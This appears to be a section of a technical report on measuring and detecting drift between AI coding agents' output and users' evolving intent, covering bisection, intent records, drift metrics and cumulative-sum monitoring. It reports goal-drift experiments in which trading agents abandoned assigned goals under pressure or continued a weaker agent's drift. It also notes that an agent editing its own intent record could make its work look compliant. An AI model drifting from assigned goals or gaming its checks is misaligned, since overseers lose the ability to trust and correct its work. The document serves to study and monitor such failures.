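In *A Characterization Study of Merge Conflicts in Java Projects*, Shen, Gulzar and colleagues (2023) merged, compiled and tested Java projects to find all three kinds of conflict. *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools* (2024) also uses each project's tests to judge whether a merge is correct, and shows that evaluations without such a check can be misleading. But tests can reveal a contradiction only if someone has written a test for the behaviour involved.

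Sometimes nobody could have written the test, because the user had not decided what it should check for. In *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that asks agents to make slow tools "asynchronous", so that other work can continue while they run. One agent's version returns a job number to check later, another's still makes the caller wait, and a third's relies on a message when the job is done. Each version fits the wording of the request and passes its own tests, but the three don't work together.

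### Finding the version where a fault began

When a user discovers a fault, version control can help date it. Bisection searches for the first bad version by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. Suppose a user saved 60 versions of the budgeting app over six weeks. The first is good and the last is bad. If version 30 is also bad, the fault began in versions 2 to 30; otherwise, it began in versions 31 to 60.

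Each check halves the number of candidate versions, so six checks are enough for up to 64 (2⁶ = 64). If version 23 is the first bad one, the user would test versions 30, 15, 23, 19, 21 and 22. Git can run the search automatically if a program can perform the test. The user can then read the diff for version 23 and the log of that session to see whether the agent made a mistake or followed an instruction.

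The method also works for prose. A researcher who wrote "may cause" and later finds "causes" in the paper can search earlier drafts to find when the wording changed.

Bisection needs a test that gives the correct answer every time, since one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. If a language model judges each version and is right 95% of the time, the chance of six correct answers in a row is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Judging each version three times and taking the majority raises this to about 96% if the errors are independent, but doesn't help if the model misreads the requirement the same way each time.

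The fault must also stay in the work once it appears. If the agent broke the bank import in version 10, repaired it in version 20 and broke it again in version 50, version 30 would pass. The search would then find version 50 and miss the first failure.

When a requirement changes, a test for the new requirement can fail on versions that were correct at the time. For example, if the user switched from monthly to weekly budgets after two weeks, a test for weekly budgets fails on every version from those two weeks. If the agent never made the switch, no version passes, so there is no good version to start from. The date the requirement changed is in the intent record rather than the code.

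Bisection is also less useful when divergence builds up gradually. The user could search for the first version whose distance from current intent exceeds 0.30, but that version may have added only the last of many small deviations. Bisection is better suited to large, sudden losses, such as those that make up most of the damage in DELEGATE-52.

Bisection can work correctly and still point to the wrong cause. In the scheduling library described earlier, the agent's mistake caused no test failures until developers added more code, so bisection would have led to their addition instead of the mistake.

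### Configuration drift

Bisection starts from a known fault, but companies that run many servers also check for faults continuously. Administrators write down the state each server should be in, such as which software it runs and who has access. A program regularly compares this declared state with the actual one, and engineers call a growing difference between the two configuration drift. Drift often begins when someone changes a server by hand and doesn't update the declaration. Depending on its settings, the program either reports the difference or restores the declared state.

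A user could do the same for the budgeting app by declaring "budgets: weekly" and "e-mail summary: off", then checking the app every night. Once the user had recorded the two changes, the next check would show that the agent had not made them, but it would miss the savings-goal screen unless it also looked for unlisted screens.

Automatic repair is risky if the declaration is out of date. Suppose the user asks the agent for weekly budgets, but nobody updates "budgets: monthly" in the declaration. The agent switches to weekly budgets, and the program changes them back that night. The check would then show perfect agreement, even though the user asked for weekly budgets and has monthly ones.

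Agents face a similar danger from documents they read at the start of a session. *Codified Context* (2026) reports that, at least twice, outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, a combat specification still named old data fields, so the agent based its damage calculations on them.

The project now has a script that warns the agent if someone has recently changed part of the code without updating its specification. The script checks only the timing of changes, so it can flag a harmless tidy-up and does not detect a specification that was wrong from the start.

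### Comparing a program with its intended design

Some users care how the parts of a program fit together, which a list of settings or features doesn't cover. Gail Murphy, David Notkin and Kevin Sullivan developed reflexion models in the 1990s to check this structure. An engineer draws the program's main parts and the expected connections between them, then specifies which files belong to each part. A tool extracts the actual connections from the code and compares them with the drawing.

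Suppose the user wants the budgeting app's screens to get all their figures from one set of budget rules, so that every screen calculates them the same way. The agent instead lets the screens read the stored data directly and pass it to the rules.

| Connection | In the intended design | In the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens use budget rules | yes | yes | agrees |
| Bank import uses storage | yes | yes | agrees |
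| Screens use storage | no | yes | diverges |
| Budget rules use storage | yes | no | absent |

"Diverges" is used more narrowly here than elsewhere, only for connections that are in the code but not in the design. The Jaccard distance would be 1 − 2/4 = 0.50, but the individual results are more useful because they show the user what to look at. The app could have this problem and still pass every test of its features. Measuring structural erosion might not reveal it either, because that measure doesn't compare the code with an intended design.

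A mismatch isn't always a fault in the code, because the user may decide that direct access to storage is acceptable and change the drawing. The method also requires someone who knows enough about software to make the drawing, and many people who build apps by conversation don't.

*The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) credits Murphy and Notkin with recognising that design documents and code drift apart, and argues that agents make the problem worse. Developers tend to change the code and put off updating the specification. An agent can then write several hundred lines a minute from the outdated specification, and the tests may still pass.

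### Keeping versions of intent

Every method in this section compares two records, so its result can be no better than the record of what the user wants. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues for turning that record into formal specifications, which are precise enough for a computer to check. It describes them as the only way to check large amounts of code that nobody reviews. But a program can fully satisfy a specification even if the user has since changed their mind or the specification never captured what they meant.

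Another approach is to infer intent after the work is done. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) uses one language model to turn a diff into a plain list of what changed, and another to compare that list, rather than the code itself, with the developer's inferred intent. If the inferred intent is wrong, the comparison can flag good work or miss bad work.

Saving an intent record that the user has approved is safer, and version control is well suited to this. Each entry can be an addition, deletion or replacement, as in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Applying every entry up to a given date to the original brief gives the requirements on that date. A reviewer can then compare the week 4 app with the week 4 requirements, without faulting it for missing a change made in week 5. The user should approve every entry, because an agent that can edit the record alone could make it match whatever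 the agent has built.

Two proposals from 2026 build this kind of record into the way people work. The first is CAIA, which Tacheny and colleagues developed at a software company. For each change, a small team agrees on a written statement of intent, which stays fixed while an agent does the work. If the team's understanding changes, it goes back and revises the statement. A change counts as finished only when the team has also updated a shared record of the product and the reasons for its design.

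About ten employees have used the supporting software since early 2026, opening 19 changes in four projects. Most of these employees describe the approach positively. Tacheny and colleagues don't report how often the record fell out of date or whether the results came closer to what the teams wanted. Their planned experiment with students will compare the accuracy of the results with and without CAIA.

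The second proposal, Agentic Consensus (Wang, Hao and colleagues), links each commitment in a project to the request behind it, the code that implements it and the evidence that it works. The evidence applies to a particular version of the code, so a test that passed in week 2 doesn't automatically count in week 6. When the code changes, a reviewer can see which commitments need checking again.

In one example, a quiz app must give exactly three hints per question. The record shows the code that creates the hints next to the code that displays them. From these, the reviewer can see that the app adds missing hints but doesn't remove extra ones, and so knows to test it with four hints. The software doesn't allow approval yet because nobody has run the tests.

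Ten people used the system on their own projects for three days and said it helped them understand agents' changes more clearly and quickly. In a separate comparison, they reviewed short cases in three formats: source extracts, an organised list of commitments, and the same list with connections between items. They scored 18 out of 20 with the extracts and 20 out of 20 with each of the other two formats. Both lost points came from how one person read a label, and the difference disappeared when answers were scored by the reasons people gave.

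The cases were therefore too easy to show whether the record improves decisions. The absence of wrong approvals is also weak evidence, because every case required the reviewer to withhold approval, and someone who rejected everything would have done as well. Three days of use is too short to show whether people would keep such a record up to date for weeks.

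## Which metrics have been proposed, and do they measure intent?

Some of the proposed metrics compare the work with a record of the user's intent, but most leave intent out. They compare the work with an earlier version of itself, an agent's behaviour with a reference, or users' reactions with their usual level. These measures may rise and fall with divergence, but they can also change for other reasons.

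### Comparing the work with a record of intent

The Jaccard distance between the budgeting app and its user's current intent was 0.50 in week 6, but that number does not show whether items were missing or unwanted. Precision and recall measure these separately. Precision is the share of the app's items that the user wants, and recall is the share of wanted items that the app has. Both were 6/9, or 0.67. If the agent removed the three unwanted items and did nothing else, precision would rise to 1 and recall would stay at 0.67.

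*Take It From Here* uses precision and recall to score how well an agent that takes over a project reconstructs the project's requirements. In all 589 cases where the agent identified exactly the right set of requirements, it still got at least one detail of their current state wrong. An evaluation that checks whether an app has budgets therefore also needs to check details such as whether those budgets are weekly.

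*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, defines an intent as one outcome that the user would recognise as their own checkpoint. The description of an intent may include what the user named, what the opening request contained or what was already in the project at the start, but nothing that the agent in the recorded session found, chose or produced. For example, it may include "budgets reset every Monday" if the user said so, but not a file name that the agent chose.

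Meta's system in *From Code Review to Code Critique* needs no written record, because a language model infers the intent from the conversation and related documents. It then scores each code change from 0 (perfect alignment) to 100 (major drift). The score rises when the change leaves an intent unmet or adds something risky or clearly out of scope. Beneficial additions don't raise it, so the savings-goal screen might not raise the score, but the model decides what is beneficial. Because each score covers only one change, it could miss a requirement that an earlier change broke.

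Specification similarity, which Wang and colleagues call "task alignment" in their position paper on coding agents, scores the agent's understanding instead of the work:

G = sim(z_H, z_C)

where z_H is the user's specification, z_C is the agent's, and "sim" is a measure such as cosine similarity or word overlap. A human annotator can supply the user's side. Wang and colleagues propose the measure but do not test it.

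The choice of "sim" decides what the measure can detect. If a and b are lists of how often each word occurs in two texts, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

"The app shows weekly budgets" and "The app shows monthly budgets" share four of their five words, so their word-overlap similarity is 0.80, although they contradict each other. "Spending limits reset every seven days" shares no words with either and scores 0, although it means nearly the same as the first. Embeddings handle paraphrase better, but "weekly" and "monthly" are close in meaning. A contradiction can therefore still score high, so comparing the specifications item by item is safer.

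### Giving important items more weight

The Jaccard distance counts every item equally. Suppose R2, one of the app's two missing features, lets the user record an expense. Without it the app is nearly useless, so the user gives R2 a weight of five and every other item a weight of one. The weighted distance is

distance = weight of mismatched items / weight of all items

The six mismatches now weigh 5 + 5 = 10, and all twelve items together weigh 16, so the distance rises from 0.50 to 10/16, or about 0.63.

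Weights can also change which repair looks most useful.

| Repair | Distance with equal weights | Distance with R2 weighted five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Restore R2 only | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Fix everything except R2 | 0.11 | 0.38 |

An agent that fixed everything except R2 would appear almost finished under equal weights, even though restoring R2 alone does more good than fixing everything else under the user's weights.

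Whoever sets the weights can change the result a lot. If the weight of five went to R1, which works, instead of R2, the distance would be 6/16, or 0.38. A company that sells the agent would benefit from choosing weights that favour whatever its agent does well, so the user should set them before seeing any scores. One way to set them is to ask the user how many ordinary features they would give up to have R2 working. The intent record should include dates for the weights as well as the requirements, because priorities change.

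Unrequested items have no weight until someone finds them. If the user considers the savings-goal screen harmless and gives it a weight of zero, the distance falls from 0.63 to 9/15, or 0.60.

Benchmark designers have to decide how much each part of a document counts without a user to consult. Laban and colleagues calibrated the scoring programs in DELEGATE-52 by removing known portions of a document and checking that the score fell in proportion. This makes the score sensitive to lost content, but a cook may still care more about one ingredient in a recipe than about all the tips.

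Even with good weights, many small successes can hide a serious failure. If R2 were the only fault in an app with 50 other requirements, the weighted distance would be 5/55, or 0.09. Reporting failures of essential requirements separately is better than relying on the average.

### Comparing the work with an earlier version

The round-trip score in DELEGATE-52 measures intent because the user wants the original document back. In an ordinary project, the distance from an earlier version mostly reflects changes the user asked for.

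Code survival has the same problem. An agent that deletes the e-mail summary as instructed scores worse than one that forgets, because the deleted code counts as not surviving.

Survival is also harder to measure than it seems. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined why earlier studies disagreed. Popescu and colleagues had found that human code lasted longer than code from every agent they studied, while Xia and Miller had found that human and agent code changed at similar rates. Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines of human and agent code for at least five months after developers accepted them. They ran 88 analyses of the same lines, varying choices such as how to follow a line that moves and whether to count lines or whole pull requests.

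Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. The researchers' choices of analysis changed the size of this difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, an autonomous agent, the result depended on those choices. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that people or agents modified Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same repository often changing together, only 3 did, no more than they would expect by chance.

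The reason for modifying a line also matters, since someone may have been fixing a mistake or following a new request. Rahman and colleagues compared automatic classifications of these reasons with human labels, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Three language models scored between 0.69 and 0.72, about as high as two people labelling the same changes, while keyword rules scored 0.38. People appeared to modify Devin's code for different reasons than human-written code only when the changes were classified by keyword rules. A study of code survival that relies on such rules could therefore count users' changes of mind as agents' errors.

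### Scores that cannot register repair

In 2025, *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* introduced the Intent Drift Score, which is meant to detect when a conversation gradually drifts from the user's goal even though each step looks correct. The score combines semantic, structural and temporal signals. In a conversation about the budgeting app, a semantic signal might reflect whether the latest messages still concern budgeting, a structural one whether the steps of the plan still fit together, and a temporal one how long a departure has lasted. The paper reports that the score has a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings on dialogue and planning benchmarks, and that it detects drift earlier than BLEU and ROUGE, which measure text overlap.

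The score is "prefix-monotone", meaning that adding turns to a conversation can never lower it. This suits an alarm, because a warning cannot disappear before anyone sees it, but it makes the score a poor measure of the current state of the work. Suppose the agent fixes all the app's faults in week 7. The distance from current intent falls from 0.50 to zero, but the score stays at its week 6 level or above. If the score also rises when the user announces a change, it will stay high even after the agent has made the change perfectly.

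This property also makes the correlation with human ratings harder to interpret. A count of turns is prefix-monotone too, and would correlate with the ratings in any set of conversations that tend to get worse. A fair test would check whether the score predicts the ratings better than the number of turns does.

An older pair of scores comes from a simulated trading experiment in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). An agent managed a fund with one assigned goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In some runs, e-mails and news articles pressed it to pursue profit instead. In others, it had to pursue profit temporarily before returning to reducing emissions. Shares that served one goal worked against the other, so the agent's trades showed which goal it was following.

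The first score measures drift through action. Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal:

drift through action = φ(baseline run) − φ(test run)

The baseline is a run without pressure or a temporary goal. If the agent invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The second score measures drift through inaction, which is the agent's failure to sell shares it bought for the temporary goal. Let ψ be the share of the final portfolio that still consists of them:

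drift through inaction = ψ(test run) − ψ(baseline run)

Both scores replace negative values with zero. Arike and colleagues explain that only movement away from the goal is a safety concern. But random variation alone can then produce a positive average. If an agent does 0.1 better than its baseline in half of the runs and 0.1 worse in the other half, its average drift is 0.05 instead of zero.

When the prompt simply told the four models to make a profit, their scores for drift through action under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling them that this was their only goal reduced drift significantly. After a temporary goal, drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost no new shares of the wrong kind, but it kept more of the old ones as the temporary phase grew longer. This resembles an agent that builds new features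 correctly but leaves withdrawn ones in place.

Arike and colleagues advised against using the test to compare future models, because the strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already showed very little drift after a temporary goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Inherited Goal Drift* that newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost none under the original pressure. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, many of them continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift in all of these tests. This matters for long projects, where an agent often continues work that a weaker one began.

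Menon and colleagues also changed the score so that an agent could recover fully. Theirs depends only on what the agent holds at time t:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investments − misaligned investments) / total budget

Suppose an agent receives 1 unit of money in each of 20 quarters. It buys the wrong shares for five quarters, then sells them all for what it paid and invests everything correctly from then on. In total it has had 25 units to invest, including the 5 it recovered, and has put 20 into the right shares. If the baseline agent always invests correctly, the original score for drift through action is 1 − 20/25 = 0.2. The newer score is zero, because the portfolio now contains only the right shares. A user who wants to know what is wrong with the work today needs a score like the newer one, though a separate history of faults is also useful.

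Some of the measured drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini stopped drifting when the prompt specified that the whole budget included shares it already held. Another weakness of the original score as a measure of intent is that its baseline is the agent's own behaviour. If the agent misunderstands the goal from the start and makes the same mistake under pressure, its drift score is zero.

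### The Agent Stability Index

The Agent Stability Index has a similar weakness. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes it for monitoring teams of agents over hundreds of interactions. It treats the first 20 interactions as normal and measures how far later ones depart from them. It combines twelve measures in four groups:

ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B

C covers the consistency of answers and reasoning, T covers tool use, and I covers coordination between agents. B covers output length, new kinds of error and how often people have to step in. Each letter stands for the average of three measures, on a scale where 1 means perfectly stable.

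An agent that keeps building monthly budgets after the user has asked for weekly ones can score close to 1 on the index, while one that switches as requested may score lower because it may need different tools and give different answers. Rath calls human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator", but gives it only 0.067 of the total weight. If people went from never correcting the agents to correcting every interaction, and nothing else changed, the index would fall from 1 to about 0.93, far above the proposed alarm level of 0.75.

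All of Rath's results come from 847 simulated workflows, and the simulation also generated the correctness labels. Rath reports that task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in drifting systems, but this drop follows from the simulation's assumptions and was not observed in real agents. This is easy to miss because Rath writes in the limitations section that the data "derives from enterprise applications in financial services". The simulation may still be useful for trying out the index, but it provides no evidence about how often real agents drift or whether the index would detect it.

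### Comparing users' reactions with a baseline

Pushback seems closer to intent than an agent's consistency does because it comes from the user, but it depends on both the number of faults and the share of them that the user notices and mentions. Suppose an app has 10 faults in week 2 and the user complains about 60% of them, or six. By week 6 it has 20 faults, but the user checks less and complains about only 25%, so pushback falls to five complaints even though the number of faults has doubled.

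*SWE-Together* (2026) uses a simulated user to compare agents more fairly. It replays recorded sessions with different agents and reports how often the simulated user has to correct each one, alongside the correctness of the result. It also checks that the simulated user still makes the original user's requests, since an agent's replies can lead the conversation elsewhere. Using a simulated user removes differences in how closely real users pay attention, but it cannot show whether the person who ran the original session would have been satisfied.

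### The metrics side by side

| Metric | Reference | Data needed | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted distance | Current intent | Dated requirements with weights and a check for each | User's time | Wishes nobody wrote down |
| Meta's drift score | Intent inferred from the conversation | Conversation and code change | Several model calls per change | Wrongly inferred intent |
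| Specification similarity | User's specification | Both specifications in writing | Human annotation | Faulty work by an agent that understood correctly |
| Paired gap in IntentFlux | Same task with fixed requirements | Two versions of a task, with tests | Repeated runs | Ongoing projects, which have no second version |
| Round-trip score | Original document | Reversible edits | A scoring program for each document type | Badly executed edits that are easy to reverse |
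| Code survival | Code the agent wrote | Logs and saved versions | Low once automated | Unread code and stale features |
| KL divergence | Another model's probabilities | Probabilities from both models | Running a second model | Errors both models make |
| Goal-drift scores | Baseline run or fixed goal | Actions sorted by goal | Repeated simulations | Goals that change or conflict only partly |
| Agent Stability Index | First 20 interactions | Detailed logs of behaviour | Extensive monitoring | Errors present from the start |
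| Intent Drift Score | User's goal in a conversation | The conversation so far | Low, even for long conversations | Repairs |
| Pushback rate | Usual rate of complaints | User messages | Classifying the messages | Faults nobody notices or mentions |

For a project of several weeks, the weighted distance is the best main measure because it is the only one here that compares the whole current state of the work with what the user now wants. Code survival and pushback are easy to add and can indicate where to look.

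### Can text similarity or an AI judge make the comparison?

Someone or something still has to decide whether the work meets each item. Measuring how much of a text has changed is easy but unreliable. If an agent changes "warn at 90% of budget" to "warn at 50% of budget" in a 3,000-character settings file, 99.97% of the characters are still the same.

Laban and colleagues tested how well several general methods reproduced the DELEGATE-52 scoring programs' ranking of 9,851 damaged or intact documents. The best method used GPT 5.4 as a judge to rate how closely each document matched the original in meaning. Its rank correlation with the programs was 0.63. This fell to 0.47 on a harder set of about 4,600 documents whose length was within 20% of the original, where missing text no longer revealed the damage.

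Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other explains. That share was about 22% on the harder set, the basis for the paper's statement that general methods capture at most 25%. On the full set, it is about 40%. The harder set is more relevant to strong models, because the damage they do is mostly wrong content rather than missing content.

Character and word comparisons penalised harmless rewording, while embeddings and AI judges gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. An AI judge is therefore most likely to miss the faults that a busy user would also miss. The scoring programs are imperfect too, which may explain some of the disagreement.

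Meta's drift score did much better in its own test. On 118 code changes, the model's ratings agreed almost perfectly with those of human annotators, with a weighted kappa of 0.907. This version of kappa penalises larger disagreements more heavily, so on a five-level scale, confusing perfect alignment with major drift counts 16 times as much as being wrong by one level.

Two differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Meta's researchers chose changes from across the whole scale, and high agreement is easier to reach on those than on similar cases. Their model also compared a short description of the change with a list of intents, using the same written rules as the annotators, whereas the judge in DELEGATE-52 had to find small errors in whole documents. The second difference suggests giving a judge one requirement at a time and asking for evidence, though neither study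 compared that method with an overall rating.

The result also doesn't establish that the annotators understood what users intended. In Meta's related test of inferred intent, a member of the research team wrote the reference intents. A model can agree with a careful outsider about what a conversation implies even when both misunderstand the developer.

Cost is a smaller obstacle for one user than for a benchmark. Laban and colleagues put the cost of GPT 5.4's judgements at about $4 per thousand, so checking nine requirements every day for six weeks would cost about $1.50. A large program would cost more to read than their short documents. An ordinary test is still the better choice for any requirement it can check.

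### A small validation study

None of these metrics has been compared with users' own ratings over weeks of work, but a study with ten people could make a start. Each would work with an agent on their own project for six weeks and keep an intent record with weights. Once a week, they would try out and rate five versions of the work in random order, without seeing dates or scores:

- the current version, shown twice;
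- a version from an earlier week;
- a copy of the current version with a planted fault, such as the wrong warning level;
- a copy with a harmless change, such as tidier code.

The user would spend ten minutes on the same tasks with each version, rate how far that version is from what they want now, and list anything wrong. They would rate the current version twice, and the difference between those ratings would show how consistent they are. Complaints about things missing from the intent record would show how much it leaves out.

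The scores should stay hidden because a user who sees "0.63" may look harder for faults. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to label drift in conversations with older adults, and the researchers similarly settled their own reference labels without seeing the model's. Their labels recorded departures from a planned session, not from what the older adults wanted, so the user's own rating is needed here. Hiding the dates will work less well because people often recognise their latest version.

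The study would produce 300 ratings, but they would come from only ten independent projects. Treating every rating as independent would repeat the mistake that made Devin's code appear to change sooner. A simpler analysis would compare, within each project, how well the metric and a crude measure, such as the number of changed lines, predict the user's ratings. If the two were equally good, the metric would predict better in at least nine of the ten projects only about 1% of the time (11/1,024).

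A good metric should also rise after a planted fault, stay the same after a harmless change and fall after a repair. If it detects a planted fault that the user missed, its disagreement with the user should count in its favour.

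## How soon can slow divergence be detected, and how often is checking worth it?

Suppose the user of the budgeting app audits every session against the intent record and counts the new violations. In the first weeks, the audits find an average of one violation per session. The average then rises to two, perhaps because the code has become harder to change. No single audit looks alarming, because even a healthy project sometimes has two or three violations in a session. But over the next 20 sessions, the rise adds about 20 violations.

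### Why a limit on one session misses slow change

The simplest alarm goes off when a single audit finds a set number of violations. In lecture slides on quality control, Bourazas explains that such a rule works well for large, abrupt shifts but ignores earlier observations.

If violations occur independently, their counts follow a Poisson distribution. An alarm set at five violations in a session would then give a false alarm about once every 270 sessions, but would take 19 sessions on average to detect a doubling in the violation rate. Setting it at four cuts the delay to seven sessions but raises the frequency of false alarms to about one every 53 sessions.

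### Adding up small excesses

The statistician E. S. Page published a better method in 1954, the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each audit, the user adds the number of violations to a running sum, subtracts a fixed allowance k, and replaces any negative result with zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + violations − k)

The alarm goes off when the sum reaches a limit. The allowance lies between the normal average and the average the user wants to detect, so the sum tends to fall in a healthy project and rise in a deteriorating one.

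*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies the method to the steps of a model's reasoning, gives the general rule for choosing what to add. It is the logarithm of how much more probable an observation is after the change than before it. For x violations and averages of one and two, this is

ln [P(x if the average is 2) / P(x if the average is 1)] = x ln 2 − 1

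Dividing by ln 2 gives x − 1.44, so the allowance is 1.44. After the rise, the sum grows by an average of 2 − 1.44 = 0.56 a session and reaches a limit of 4 in about seven sessions. In this example, the average doubles from session 5:

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
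| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.80 | 2.36 | 2.92 | 2.48 | 4.04 |

The alarm goes off in session 11, although no audit found more than three violations.

*Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a study of radio signals, explains why the sum must not fall below zero. Without that rule, 20 healthy sessions would lower the sum to about −8.8, and a deteriorating project would then need about 16 sessions to bring it back to zero.

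### Speed and false alarms

A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. The figures below assume Poisson counts and an audit after every session.

| Alarm rule | Average sessions to notice the rise | Average sessions between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Four violations in one audit | 7 | 53 |
| Five violations in one audit | 19 | 270 |
| Cumulative sum reaches 4 | 7 | about 115 |
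| Cumulative sum reaches 6 | 11 | about 500 |

With a limit of 4, the cumulative sum detects the rise about as quickly as the four-violation rule, with fewer than half as many false alarms. A healthy project of 30 sessions would still have roughly a one in five chance of a false alarm.

The user doesn't have to audit every session separately. An audit of three sessions should find three violations on average before the rise and six after it. With three times the allowance, the sum then grows by about 1.7 per audit and reaches 4 at the second or third audit, which is still six to nine sessions after the rise. The user should count only new violations, because recounting old ones at every audit would raise the sum even if nothing new had gone wrong.

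It is harder to know what is normal for a project. An average of one violation per session, measured over ten sessions, has a standard error of about 0.3, so the true average could easily be 1.4. The sum would then have little tendency to fall, and false alarms would be common. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) calls it impractical to assume a known baseline for the outputs of generative AI, and proposes a method that learns from past observations how the data may have shifted. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found in simulations of groups of agents that fixed baselines flag legitimate change, while continually updated ones adjust to slow change and miss it.

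### Failures that need an immediate check

A single audit with six or more violations triggers the cumulative sum's alarm, since 6 − 1.44 is above the limit. But if the agent deletes a year of recorded expenses and does nothing else wrong, that may count as only one violation, and the sum goes down because 1 is less than 1.44. Rare large failures also caused most of the damage to documents in DELEGATE-52, so severity needs a separate alarm.

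*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) suggests that an agent ask a person whenever it meets a case that earlier guidance doesn't cover. For example, an agent that has processed thousands of refunds below $100 should ask before its first refund of $1,000 or more. If nobody is available, the agent should take only reversible actions. The budgeting agent could work on a copy of the expense data and wait for approval before changing the original.

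When divergence rises slowly, a user can respond to an alarm by checking more often instead of abandoning the project. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) describes a procedure that, after an alarm, collects data as fast as possible until the alarm subsides or the process stops. A user who normally audits every third session could similarly audit every session for a while.

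### Tests on AI agents

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this kind of monitoring for language models, but notes that each output may depend on earlier ones. The Poisson calculation above doesn't account for this. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses the same kind of monitoring within a single answer to detect where a model starts making things up. Two other studies examine settings closer to long projects.

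Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested cumulative sum alarms on 2,823 agent runs with three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The monitor learned from healthy runs to predict the next step, then added up how far the actual steps differed from its predictions. It detected 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of the five collections of runs that contained them. Slow goal drift went undetected by every monitor that relied on how surprising each step was.

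Dubey also had to recalibrate the alarm for each model. With settings learned from Qwen 2.5, it went off in 75% of healthy Llama 3.1 runs and could hardly distinguish them from failures. It worked well once it was calibrated on Llama runs. A user who switches models in week 4 may therefore need a new baseline.

Two simple programs did better than the monitor. One recalculated an agent's reported total from the data the agent had received, and the other checked whether the agent had made every required tool call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, whereas the monitor caught 54% and gave 11 false alarms. Dubey had written the programs after looking at failures in the same set of runs, but they also caught 93% of failures in 120 later runs, again with no false alarms.

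In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had three older models track budgets, stocks of goods and other changing records over 100 turns. With the whole conversation in the context window, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It stayed between 65% and 71% when the models received a verified summary of the current state instead. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell, its repeated answers became more alike, so a monitor looking for erratic behaviour would have missed the decline. The decline began immediately, so there was no earlier period to use as a baseline.

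To remove that early decline, Şenol also tested the alarms on conversations with verified summaries, in which accuracy fell only when the questions became harder. A cumulative sum of accuracy detected 6 of 18 such changes within 33 turns for one model and 1 of 18 for another.

One reason is that a single conversation contains little data. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy that a simple threshold on average accuracy can detect. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, it is

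drop = (1.645σ₀ + 0.842σ₁) / √n

where n is the number of right-or-wrong checks and σ = √(p(1 − p)) for accuracy p, calculated before (σ₀) and after (σ₁) the drop. Starting from 80% accuracy, 20 checks can detect a drop of about 24 percentage points. Pooling six conversations reduces this to about 10 points.

By the same formula, a user would need about 69 checks to notice that the share of requirements the app meets had fallen from 90% to 80%. At ten checks a session, that takes seven sessions. The formula assumes the checks are independent, and retesting an unchanged feature adds almost no information. A company could pool results from similar projects, but most individual users can't.

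Neither study lasted for weeks or compared the work with a user's changing intent.

### What late discovery costs

*Requirements After the First Edit* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,553 SWE-chat sessions for requirements that users stated after the agent had started editing. About twice as much of the agent's earlier code was deleted or replaced after these requirements as after comparable edits. *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), an article about the study, reports an average of 57.5 lines deleted or replaced over the next five edits, compared with 29.4 after comparable edits, a ratio of 1.96 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.82). About 74% of the deleted or replaced lines had already survived at least three edits.

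The ratio doesn't show that the late requirements caused all the extra deletion. Matching the edits more closely lowered the ratio to 1.66, with an interval (0.97 to 2.71) that just includes 1, or no difference. The measure also counts some moved or reformatted lines as deleted.

Agents in one experiment received the same requirement either at the start or in a second round. They replaced 9.3 lines in the second round if the requirement came late and 0.1 if it came early. However, one of the two models replaced fewer lines across both rounds when the requirement came late. The finished programs passed 92.9% of tests with the late requirement and 95.0% with the early one.

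*Pipeline Mag's Requirements After the First Edit Cost Coding Agents Double* (2026) reports that warning the agent that a requirement was coming, without saying what it was, made no detectable difference (the average change was 0.16 lines). These runs used only one coding tool, Aider, so results might differ with other tools.

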